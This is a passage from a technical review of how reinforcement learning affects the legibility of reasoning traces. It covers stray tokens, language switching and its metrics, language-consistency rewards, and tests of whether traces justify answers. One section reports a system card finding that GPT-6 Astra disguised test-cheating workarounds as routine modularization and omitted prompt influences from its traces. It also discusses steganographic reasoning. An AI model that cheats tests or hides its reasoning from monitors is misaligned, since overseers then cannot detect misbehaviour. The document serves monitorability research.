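Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use with GRPO and no KL penalty. The model's results on unrelated tests hardly changed, while supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy made it forget a lot. To find the cause, they compared four training objectives on the science questions. Models trained on fresh samples from the current model stayed closest to the original, even though one of the two objectives that used such samples never penalized wrong answers. *Retaining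 by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples, and reports that supervised fine-tuning forgets substantially less when the current model generates the training text at every epoch.

These experiments measured forgetting through benchmark scores, so they do not show whether the traces stayed readable. Shenfeld and colleagues also say the pattern is untested at frontier scale.

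RL's Razor is compatible with drift on novel tasks, because even the closest successful policy can be far from the starting model. Its divergence from that model is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the starting model's success rate. This is 0.7 nats for a task that the model solves half the time and 6.9 nats for one that it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Sullivan and Koller rely on this point and on evidence from ProRL, a long training run covered in a later section, that models can learn new behavior on tasks they could not do before. An auditor cannot tell from the divergence what has changed. In Qwen's case, much of the change was in the token that ends the response.

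### Temperature, entropy and length budgets

In a February 2026 study from SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, researchers tried to cause drift. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used GRPO with five rollouts per question, and another language model rated how readable the traces were.

Sampling at a high temperature was the most effective method. The temperature $T$ divides every logit before softmax, so a value above 1 flattens the distribution. In the earlier example, where an English word had a probability of 90% and ten others had 1% each, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the English word to 67% and raises each of the others to 3.3%. Very rare tokens gain proportionally more. A token with a probability of one in a million becomes up to 100 times as likely, and a full vocabulary contains many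 such tokens.

Several GSM8K runs with a temperature of 1.5 and a small entropy bonus produced more and more stray tokens while accuracy rose or held steady. The tokens included "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase for "does not mean", and many recurred across runs with different seeds. When the researchers removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, they saw few or no stray tokens. On Big-Math, a larger and harder dataset, stray tokens appeared at a temperature of 1.5 even without the bonus. They persisted when the researchers sampled the trained model at a temperature of 1, so the model had learned to write them.

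The researchers had hoped that a penalty for missing a token budget would make the 7B model compress its reasoning into a private shorthand. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model instead learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. When they reduced the budget gradually and tolerated small deviations, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and stayed generally legible, but accuracy fell to 47% from a peak of 80%. They found no good examples in any run of reasoning that was illegible but still worked.

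The SPAR researchers also made the KL coefficient $\beta$ negative, which turns the penalty into a reward for moving away from the reference model. The policy often solved the problem in clear English and then added a long run of junk, in one case hundreds of punctuation marks. Junk after the solution increases the divergence without putting the answer at risk, so it is the easiest way to get the extra reward. Temperature mattered here too. At 0.3, models with a coefficient of −0.05 often remained fully legible after two passes through the dataset, presumably because they rarely sampled any junk that training could reinforce.

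High temperatures and negative coefficients are unusual in practice, so the study gives no estimate of how often drift occurs in ordinary training. But a developer can check these two settings when stray tokens start to appear.

### Whether illegible text does any work

In the high-temperature runs, the stray tokens seemed to serve no purpose. The surrounding reasoning was complete and correct, and the model apparently worked around them. The SPAR researchers thought a longer run might teach a model to use such tokens, since they would already appear in its output.

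Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) had suggested the opposite. When Jose removed the illegible parts from traces of DeepSeek-R1 and let the model continue from what was left, accuracy fell considerably. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the removed text was useful to the model although people could not read it.

Some of that illegibility came from a faulty server. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, changing only the company that hosted R1. Both runs used the same 100 science questions with three rollouts each, and the same model graded legibility. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No trace in the rerun scored above 5, whereas Jose's paper reported scores above 7 for 29% of traces. The share of incorrect answers fell from 40% to 29%. On the questions with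 the least legible traces in Jose's data, that share fell from 78% to 48%.

Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but defended the narrower finding that the model makes some use of the illegible text. Illegible reasoning could be better than no reasoning but worse than legible reasoning. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had not tested this.

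The deletion test is also flawed, because removing part of a trace can lower accuracy even if that part held no information. The model must continue from a text unlike anything it would have written. The number of tokens may also matter. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 frontier models filler tokens unrelated to the task, and accuracy on synthetic reasoning tasks rose by up to 13 percentage points. So a passage can help by giving the model more computation, even if its words mean nothing. In the paper's training experiments, neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning produced a benefit from filler that lasted at test time.

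Sullivan and Koller checked for this in their GSM8K models by replacing each trace with one of similar length from another question. The probability of the original answer dropped for every model, by 0.69 on average in one RLVR-trained Llama run. The content of those traces therefore mattered, but they were readable English, and a trace about a different problem can mislead the model. To test gibberish, an auditor could compare the effect of deleting it with the effect of replacing it with filler of the same length. The SPAR researchers suggest training one copy of a base model on the unedited outputs and another on the same outputs without the gibberish, then comparing their accuracy. That way, neither copy would face unfamiliar text at test time.

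### Legibility in frontier models

Strange wording occurs in the reasoning traces of frontier models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce fragments of GPT-5's internal reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which phrases such as "Ear illusions" appear between stray quotation marks. According to nostalgebraist, traces of OpenAI's o3 on science questions typically begin in odd but readable English and soon become much harder to follow, while those of a properly hosted R1 stay fluent throughout. Users also complain about the finished prose of Anthropic's Claude models. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

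The most detailed developer account for 2026 models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports that Astra's traces are less monitorable than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the card's definition, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means that the traces contain less incriminating information about the model's misbehavior. In the tests, a second model reads the trace and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced Astra's answer. A trace fails this test if it is empty, or if it is fluent but never mentions the hint.

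OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, including more empty or nearly empty ones. When it compared longer traces of equal length, the gap mostly disappeared in three of the test environments. It remained in two others, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions in health queries. In those two, the traces gave a seemingly independent reason for the answer without mentioning what had influenced it, which can happen even in ordinary English.

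The evidence about wording itself is slight. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as normal modularization of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI judges Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, though not necessarily deliberately so. In two other environments, Astra's final answers disclosed the prompt's influence more often than its predecessor's did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides its real reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

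## Measuring language switching and deciding whether to suppress it

Language switching is easier to measure than most other kinds of drift because a program can count changes of language without analyzing what the text means. However, the usual measures can rank two models in opposite orders by how much they switch.

### Counting switches in a trace

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied models that reason in Chinese and English. To count language switches, their program first removes text that belongs to neither language, such as formulas, digits, operators and Greek letters. It also skips single letters, function names such as "sin" and short runs of capitals such as "ABC", which usually name variables or shapes. It then labels each remaining run of characters as Chinese or English by its script and counts each change of label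 as one switch. An auditor should also strip any program code from the traces, because its keywords are in English whatever language the author speaks.

Consider this short response to a Chinese prompt, modeled on one of their examples:

> 因为 $x = 0$,除法会 undefined。所以点在 $y$ 轴上,which means $\theta = \pi/2$。

It means "Because $x = 0$, the division is undefined. So the point is on the $y$ axis, which means $\theta = \pi/2$." Without the formulas, the labels are Chinese, English, Chinese, English, which is three switches. If the program had kept the symbols and treated them as English, it would have counted seven.

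The response has eight Chinese words and three English ones, so 27% of its words are outside the prompt's language. The figure is 63% by characters, because "undefined" alone has nine letters, while the eight Chinese words have eleven characters in total. Li and colleagues count tokens, which gives a third figure, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both use the same unit.

For a set of responses, three numbers are useful:

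- The share of responses with at least one switch. It rises with length even if the rate per token stays the same, so it is best to compare models at similar lengths.
- The average number of switches per response. It does not show how long the model stays in the other language.
- The fraction of text outside the prompt's language. Only this number catches a response to a Chinese prompt that is entirely in English, since such a response contains no switch.

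Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, use a single number that works for any number of languages. They split each trace into lines, label each line with fastText, a text classifier that can identify languages, and average the language shares over all traces. The language-mixing entropy is the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

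where $p_\ell$ is the share of language $\ell$. For 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French, $H$ is 1.03 with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a single language and 1.10 for three equal shares.

This entropy is an imperfect measure of language switching. It is 0 if every trace is in English, even when every prompt was in Arabic. If half the traces are entirely in English and half entirely in French, it is 0.69, although no trace switches languages. It also misses switches within a line. The classifier would label the example above as one Chinese line, or as unknown if its confidence fell below 0.5.

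Script is enough to tell Chinese from English, but telling French from English requires a classifier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) strip code and formulas from each trace and count it as Greek if at least 90% of the remaining letters are Greek. A long trace can pass this test even if it contains a whole paragraph of English, so they also label the sentences of about 150 traces per condition by hand and report switches per 100 sentences.

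### Switching by stage of training

Li and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training on Chinese and English versions of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives their results for the Chinese prompts.

| Model | Latest type of training | Responses with a switch | Switches per response | Tokens outside Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
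| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction tuning | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Instruction tuning here means supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both stages favor responses in one language, because people write demonstrations mostly in one language and prefer answers in one language. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes that pressure. In the Qwen family, switching falls with instruction tuning and rises steeply with RLVR. On English prompts, these models switch languages in at most 0.6% of responses.

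Length explains only a small part of the rise in switching. Responses to Chinese prompts averaged 672 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1,580 for QwQ-32B-Preview. If the instruction-tuned model switched at the same rate per token but wrote responses as long as QwQ's, about 20% of them would contain a switch, far below QwQ's 77.4%. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR, because developers usually combine it with other training. Li and colleagues therefore call their claim about its role preliminary.

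In the DeepSeek rows, R1 switched languages in more than twice as many responses as R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek had added a language reward to R1 to reduce the mixing it reported in R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. Greedy decoding detects a switch only where that token is in the other language, whereas a long sampled response would probably also include a Chinese or English word with a probability of 1%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that greedy decoding causes more repetition in long reasoning and large differences between checkpoints, so its evaluations use a temperature of 0.6 instead. An auditor should sample with the settings that users will have.

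Which model appears less consistent also depends on the measure. R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its tokens outside Chinese, more than twice R1's share, but its switching responses had about two switches each, while R1's had about 16. This pattern fits R1-Zero occasionally writing a long English passage or an entire English response, and R1 often inserting short English terms into Chinese text. R1-Zero is the less consistent model, as DeepSeek said, when measured by the fraction of text outside the prompt's language.

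Li and colleagues found that the most common switches in QwQ-32B-Preview were short phrases, such as "undefined" in a Chinese sentence. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait" and "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

### Whether training selects the switches

Li and colleagues prompted checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1 with English MATH500 problems to see how RLVR increases switching. Other researchers had made this model by applying GRPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

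| Training step | Responses that switch | Average score, switching | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Up to step 800, responses that switch languages score higher than those in one language, so selection makes switching more common. At step 1,200 the responses in one language score higher, but switching still spreads to all responses by step 1,800, so selection for correct answers does not explain this later increase.

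The samples also seem small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint, with only nine in a single language at step 1,200. This model may not be typical either, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 did not switch on any English prompt in the same study. The table makes selection plausible in early training, but confirming it would take larger samples and several training runs.

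### Drift toward the dominant language

Selection should be strongest where a model reasons much better in one language than in another. Park, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) by translating GSM8K into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian and training small models on the translations with GRPO. They measured the share of words in the prompt's language, using script to identify the language of each word.

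| Model and prompt language | Words in that language, before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Chinese | 95.5% | 94.1% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Korean | 90.5% | 82.4% | 46.8% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 97.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 98.8% | 99.3% | 34.8% | 39.7% |

The Llama model stopped using Ukrainian almost completely. Most of the change happened between steps 100 and 250, when its accuracy also rose sharply. Before training, it had solved 80.2% of the problems in English, so a rollout that switched to English was more likely to earn the reward. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies the imbalance between languages in pre-training, and that the languages with the least training data are the worst affected.

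The Llama results fit that account, but the Qwen model kept using Ukrainian even though it was also far better in English, at 73.8% before training. Both models began with almost the same share of Ukrainian words. A large gap in ability therefore does not guarantee a collapse within a given run. The Qwen model's accuracy in Ukrainian stayed low because it did not switch to English, which was easier for it.

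Training on harder problems can increase language switching. After 1,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, the same Qwen model still wrote 94% of its words in Korean on the GSM8K test. When Park and colleagues mixed in SimpleRL-Zoo, a harder dataset, the share was 89% after 1,000 steps and 14.5% after 2,000. On MATH500 it fell to 2.1%, while accuracy reached 46.7%, compared with 25.7% for the model trained for 1,000 steps on GSM8K alone. The large drop thus came from the combination of harder problems and longer training.

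Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished models. Across up to 15 languages, mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with task difficulty. The final answers mostly stayed in the user's language, so an auditor who checks only the answers, or only English prompts, can miss most of the switching. Models distilled from R1 also mixed languages more than the models they started from. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average entropy on logic puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23.

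### What happens when a mask removes the other language

If training selects switches because they help, removing them should reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this with a token mask, a rule that sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest. They applied it to QwQ-32B-Preview while the finished model wrote its responses. (A later section covers masks during training.)

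On the Chinese version of MATH500, the model answered 90.6% of the problems correctly when it could switch languages. Allowing only Chinese outside formulas lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). The same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance examination. Li and colleagues suggest that the model is better at these problems in Chinese, because it has seen most of them in Chinese, but still tends to switch to English.

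They also compared the full response with and without a switch at individual positions, including some where the model would not have switched by itself. In the MATH500 test set, 241 switches turned a wrong answer into a correct one, 204 did the reverse, and 1,699 made no difference. Changing one word can alter the rest of a long solution, so some gains and losses would occur even if the language did not matter. The small surplus of helpful switches is therefore only weak evidence that switching in general helps.

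A small neural network, trained to predict from the model's internal activations which switches help, did a little better. When Li and colleagues used it to block or force switches, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.0) and 2.9 points on the Gaokao problems (standard deviation 2.1) over five splits of the data. This suggests that switching selectively is best for accuracy.

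None of these results shows how much accuracy a model would lose if it were trained in one language. Suppose that at one position in a Chinese trace the model gives "undefined" a probability of 90% and ten Chinese words 1% each. The mask removes "undefined" and raises each of the ten to 10%. The model now picks among ten equally likely words, some of which may be wrong in this context, and then has to continue from text it would rarely have written. A model trained under the same restriction could have learned which Chinese word to use and how to continue after it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may lower accuracy by itself.

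A mask at decoding time can also raise accuracy by forcing the model into a language it already reasons well in, so its effect mainly shows which languages the model has learned to reason in. Wang and colleagues restricted the reasoning of three R1-distilled models to one script and left the final answer free. On logic puzzles in Hindi, reasoning in Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to the unrestricted model. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when the reasoning was restricted to the prompt's own script.

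Kirouane and Petrocheilos come closer to measuring how much performance is lost through training, because they first taught models to reason in Greek. In an early comparison, the Greek traces scored 17.5 points lower than English ones, but the English questions were an easier mix. With the same questions and the same answer language, changing only the language of the trace made a difference of 1.4 points, well within the noise.

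### Teaching the language before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero mixed languages because the pre-training data of its base model was mostly Chinese and English. For R1 it began with cold-start data, a small set of readable reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how the company made it:

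1. DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning prompts and sampled several responses to each from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.
2. It kept responses with a correct answer and a readable format, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages.
3. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the traces in a more natural style, with an instruction to translate the thinking into the language of the question. Rewrites by human annotators served as its examples.
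4. People checked the results a second time.

Training on such data raises the probability of the right language at every position, so reinforcement learning begins from a model that rarely switches. But another language can still spread if responses that use it succeed more often. DeepSeek found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same cold-start data gradually lost language consistency during reinforcement learning.

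Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a more durable effect. They started with mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that use only about 4 billion parameters per token. Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned in Greek in none of 5,156 traces on Greek questions. After supervised fine-tuning, all the released models reasoned in Greek in 97% to 98% of traces, and language switches in the labeled traces fell to zero. Reinforcement learning on the Qwen version then left the share of Greek traces at 98%, although the reward did not depend on language. The Greek model gained little or nothing from reasoning in English, so switching would have earned little extra reward. By contrast, reasoning in English gave the Llama model in the Ukrainian experiment a 26-point advantage.

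In the same study, the Qwen model's accuracy on Greek mathematics problems fell from 92.9% to 83.3% after fine-tuning. Most of the loss came from answers that did not use the requested format. Among answers that did, accuracy was 96.0% before and 95.8% after, although these may be the easier problems. Three runs that differed only in random seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, while all three reasoned in Greek, so a drop of a few points in a single training run is hard to distinguish from noise.

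Results depend heavily on the quality of the traces. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a language model solve each question afresh in Greek and kept only the traces that reached a correct answer. They avoided translating existing English reasoning because translators tended to return a tidy summary. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, had no model that could write colloquial Cantonese, so they used machine-translated traces. After fine-tuning, their 30-billion-parameter model reasoned in Cantonese, but its traces were about a tenth as long and its benchmark average fell by 12.5 points. Their 8-billion-parameter model lost 20.5 points and left its reasoning empty in 64.5% of responses. They attribute these results to the training data, because a quarter of the smaller model's examples deliberately contained no reasoning and the translated traces for both models were short.

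Fine-tuning can also make a model keep reasoning in one language when asked to use another. An early Greek model, trained only to reason in Greek, still reasoned in Greek on all 1,000 questions where the prompt asked it to think in English. Adding English questions with English traces to the training data restored English reasoning for English questions, but the new model still followed explicit requests to think in English less than half the time.

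### Rewards for language consistency

A developer can instead make language part of the reward. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward for R1 is the share of words in the target language:

$$r_{\text{lang}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

DeepSeek adds the language-consistency reward to the reward for correctness. The worked trace at the start of the section, with eight Chinese words out of eleven, would get a language reward of 0.73. In an ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency stayed stable over about 5,000 steps with this reward. Mathematics accuracy was comparable with and without it, and coding accuracy was slightly lower with it. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding accuracy because people find the result easier to read.

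Park and colleagues used the same reward in their Ukrainian and Korean experiments with the Llama model. It almost completely prevented the loss of Ukrainian, but accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower than in the unrestricted run. This larger drop fits the model's larger gap between languages. Park and colleagues also call the drift largely irreversible, because more GRPO on Korean problems did not restore Korean in a model distilled from R1. That is too strong as a general claim, given how quickly supervised fine-tuning changed the Greek models.

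Mistral used a smaller bonus for its first reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) reports that early runs mixed English, Chinese and Russian in text that was coherent but unwelcome to users. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. After removing formulas and code, it used fastText to identify the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and added 0.1 to the reward if all three matched. A correct answer in the right format earned 1.0 without the bonus. The system prompt also asked the model to use the user's language. Mistral removed the KL penalty entirely, so the low rate of switching it reports did not depend on that penalty. It says the model kept its performance on reasoning tasks and could also reason in languages outside the translated set.

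Because fastText gives each part a single label, a French trace can probably contain a few English terms and still earn the full bonus. DeepSeek's ratio falls with every foreign word, including useful technical terms. Padding can also raise it. If the target language is Greek, a trace with 50 English words of calculation and 50 Greek words scores 0.5, and adding 400 Greek filler words would raise the score to 0.9.

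Cheng and colleagues multiply instead of adding:

$$R = m_{\text{lang}} \, g_{\text{fmt}} \left(0.5\, r_t + 0.5\, \bar{r}_a\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the task score, and $\bar{r}_a$ is the average of extra scores for the length of the reasoning and the answer and for signs of step-by-step work. The factor $g_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise. The multiplier $m_{\text{lang}}$ ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the model writes mainly in Latin letters when the target is Cantonese, so a correct answer reasoned in English gets a reward of 0.

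### Additive and multiplicative rewards compared

GRPO depends on how rewards differ within a group, so the formulas can have very different effects on the same rollouts. Suppose a model answers a Cantonese prompt eight times. Two rollouts reason in English and are correct, and six reason in Cantonese and are wrong. All eight have the right format, and the extra scores used in the last row are all 1. The last two columns show the result of applying GRPO's usual normalisation to this group.

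| Reward | Correct, Cantonese | Correct, English | Wrong, Cantonese | Advantage of English rollouts | Advantage of Cantonese rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness + share of words | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Magistral's values | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Correctness × share of words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CantoneseLLM v2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

When a group's correct rollouts are all in English and its wrong ones are all in Cantonese, a small bonus for Cantonese does not weaken the pull toward English. If the language term weighs as much as correctness, all the rollouts score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if the reward is the pure product of the two terms, because every rollout scores 0. The reward in CantoneseLLM v2 adds its extra scores regardless of correctness, so it penalizes the correct English answers and reinforces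 the wrong Cantonese ones. This can establish Cantonese quickly, but it also reinforces bad reasoning. The reward can favor correctness and Cantonese together only once some rollouts have both, which is a reason to start with easy problems. Cheng and colleagues trained on GSM8K first and then on six more varied environments.

When the model has mastered a problem, every reward formula in the table gives the same advantages. If all eight rollouts are correct and four are in each language, the Cantonese ones get +1 and the English ones −1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A bonus of 0.1 for Cantonese then has as much effect as multiplying the reward for English by zero. Magistral's training avoids this by subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation over a larger batch. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the 0.1 bonus produces advantages of only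 ±0.125.

For the longer run, a developer can compare the expected rewards for reasoning in each language. Before training, the Llama model solved 53.8% of the problems in Ukrainian and 80.2% in English. If it kept its English accuracy when reasoning in English about Ukrainian prompts, Magistral's values would give an average reward of 0.68 for reasoning in Ukrainian and 0.82 for English, so the bonus would be too small to keep the model reasoning in Ukrainian. Adding the full share of words in Ukrainian to the reward would instead give 1.54 for Ukrainian and 0.80 for English. Mistral's bonus was probably enough because its larger model had a smaller gap between languages. A developer can measure this gap before training and set the bonus above it.

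With their multiplicative reward, Cheng and colleagues brought the 30-billion-parameter model's benchmark average back to 73.2, 1.2 points below its score before fine-tuning. The model reasoned in Cantonese, but still not when it wrote code. Its traces on eight test prompts averaged 155 tokens, compared with 1,442 before fine-tuning. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, so the recovered score does not show that such short reasoning is enough for longer problems.

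### Using the choice of language for exploration

Suppressing other languages also removes some variety from the rollouts. The training method *ExpLang* instead uses the choice of reasoning language to widen exploration.

Sampling in two languages could help when a model solves a problem more often in the second language. Suppose it solves a hard problem 5% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Chinese. Eight English rollouts have a 34% chance of including at least one correct answer, while four rollouts in each language have an 80% chance. A group without a correct answer contributes nothing to the update, so the mixed group is more than twice as likely to contribute. If the success rate were 5% in both languages, both groups would have a 34% chance.

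The benefit in this example comes from differences between rollouts, so the developer can still penalize switching within a trace without losing that benefit. But an accuracy reward also selects between languages and may eventually move all the reasoning into the stronger one, as it did with the Ukrainian prompts. If users need to read the trace in their own language, the developer still needs to reward that language or translate the finished trace. Translation can hide faults in the reasoning, since a translator may tidy up the passages that an auditor wants to inspect.

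## Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer

A reasoning trace can stay in one language, read fluently and still fail to justify its answer. Counting language switches will not detect this, so an auditor needs other tests, chosen according to the fault being checked for.

### Three faults in one problem

Take the problem "Maya buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives away 9 pens. How many does she have left?" The answer is 15. The table shows three responses that end with 15, so a checker that reads only the final answer rewards all of them.

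| Fault | Trace | Final answer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | 4 + 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. | 15 | Check each step |
| Mismatch | 4 × 6 = 24. So she has 24 pens left. | 15 | Compare the trace's conclusion with the final answer |
| Unused trace | 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. | 15, whatever the trace contains | Swap or truncate the trace and let the model answer again |

A step checker has to verify both the arithmetic and which quantities each step may use. In the trace "4 + 6 = 10. 10 + 5 = 15", both sums are correct, but the problem contains no 5 and gives no reason to add packs to pens.

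Comparing the trace with the answer is easier, because the judge does not have to solve the problem. When the final answer is right, a mismatch implies that some step is wrong or missing, since complete and valid steps would have led to 15. But the comparison also misses more errors. For example, the trace with "4 + 6 = 24" passes because it concludes with 15.

A model can write a flawless trace without using it, so reading the trace will not show whether the answer depends on it. The auditor has to change the trace, for example by stopping it after "4 × 6 = 24" and asking for the answer at once, or by substituting a trace for a similar problem that ends in 17. If the model still answers 15, it did not need the original text. That is unsurprising on such an easy problem and matters more on problems that seem to require written work. If the answer changes, the trace influenced it, but its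 steps may still be invalid. As with deleting illegible text, the answer can also change because the new input is unfamiliar, so filler of the same length is a useful comparison.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, used a gentler intervention on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They planted an arithmetic error in an early step of a correct solution and let the model write the rest. In one set of runs, about 208 of at least 300 continuations still ended in the right answer. The model may have ignored the trace in these cases, or it may have corrected the error in the text that followed. An auditor has to read the continuations to tell which happened.

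They also trained simple classifiers to detect the planted errors from the model's internal activations. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at all 13 checkpoints of an RLVR run, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The errors therefore became no easier to detect from the activations as the model's answers improved. But the first checkpoint was 200 steps into training, so the study could have missed an earlier change.

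### How flawed traces earn reward

Let $s$ be the share of traces that are sound, and suppose that sound traces always lead to the right answer. Let $g$ be the chance that a flawed trace does. The share of rewarded traces that are flawed is then

$$f = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

Suppose that 30% of traces reach the right answer through sound reasoning and the rest end in a random guess among four options. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 300 earn the reward through sound reasoning and about 175 through luck, so 37% of the rewarded traces are flawed. With ten options, about 70 earn it through luck, and the flawed share falls to 19%.

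Flawed traces do not have to guess evenly. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance as

$$g = (1-\lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ the weight of random guessing, and $p$ the chance that the model prefers the right option for some other reason. It may, for instance, find the wrong options (the distractors) easy to rule out. The next table keeps 30% of the traces sound and gives the share of rewarded traces that are flawed.

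| What the flawed traces do | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| All guess at random | 37% | 19% |
| Half guess, half pick the right option 80% of the time | 55% | 51% |
| Half guess, half pick the right option 20% of the time | 34% | 26% |

If the distractors are weak, adding more of them hardly helps.

GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a sound solution. In the four-option example with random guessing, that advantage is +1.05 in a large group. Failed guesses get a negative advantage, however, and the average over all guesses is −0.45. Training therefore makes guessing rarer, on average, as long as the policy also produces sound traces for the same question. If it produces none, every rewarded trace is flawed. And if elimination always finds the right option, flawed traces succeed as often as sound ones, so the reward favors neither.

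### Making the answer harder to guess

Guo and colleagues measured how often flawed reasoning led to a right answer. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge the answers and reasoning of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and people verified its judgements. In 400 pairs of responses, the rate fell from 0.241 with two answer options to 0.095 with ten. If the models had guessed at random whenever their reasoning was flawed, and flawed reasoning had been equally common in both formats, the rate would have fallen to a fifth, or 0.048. The smaller drop suggests that the models sometimes reached the answer by elimination.

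Accuracy changed much less. The researchers trained both models on versions of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and tested them on questions with two to ten options. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.1% after training with two options and 65.8% after training with ten. Qwen2-7B averaged 58.9% and 58.8%. The models generally did better when training and test questions had a similar number of options, so they had partly learned the format.

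To isolate the effect of distractor strength, Guo and colleagues kept only one distractor per question, chosen by how often the model had wrongly picked it. They then tested the models on questions with ten options.

| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

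Weak distractors were clearly harmful. The models soon answered many of the questions with weak distractors correctly in every rollout, which leaves GRPO with no reward differences to learn from, and their responses became shorter. The strongest distractor, however, was only slightly better than a random one.

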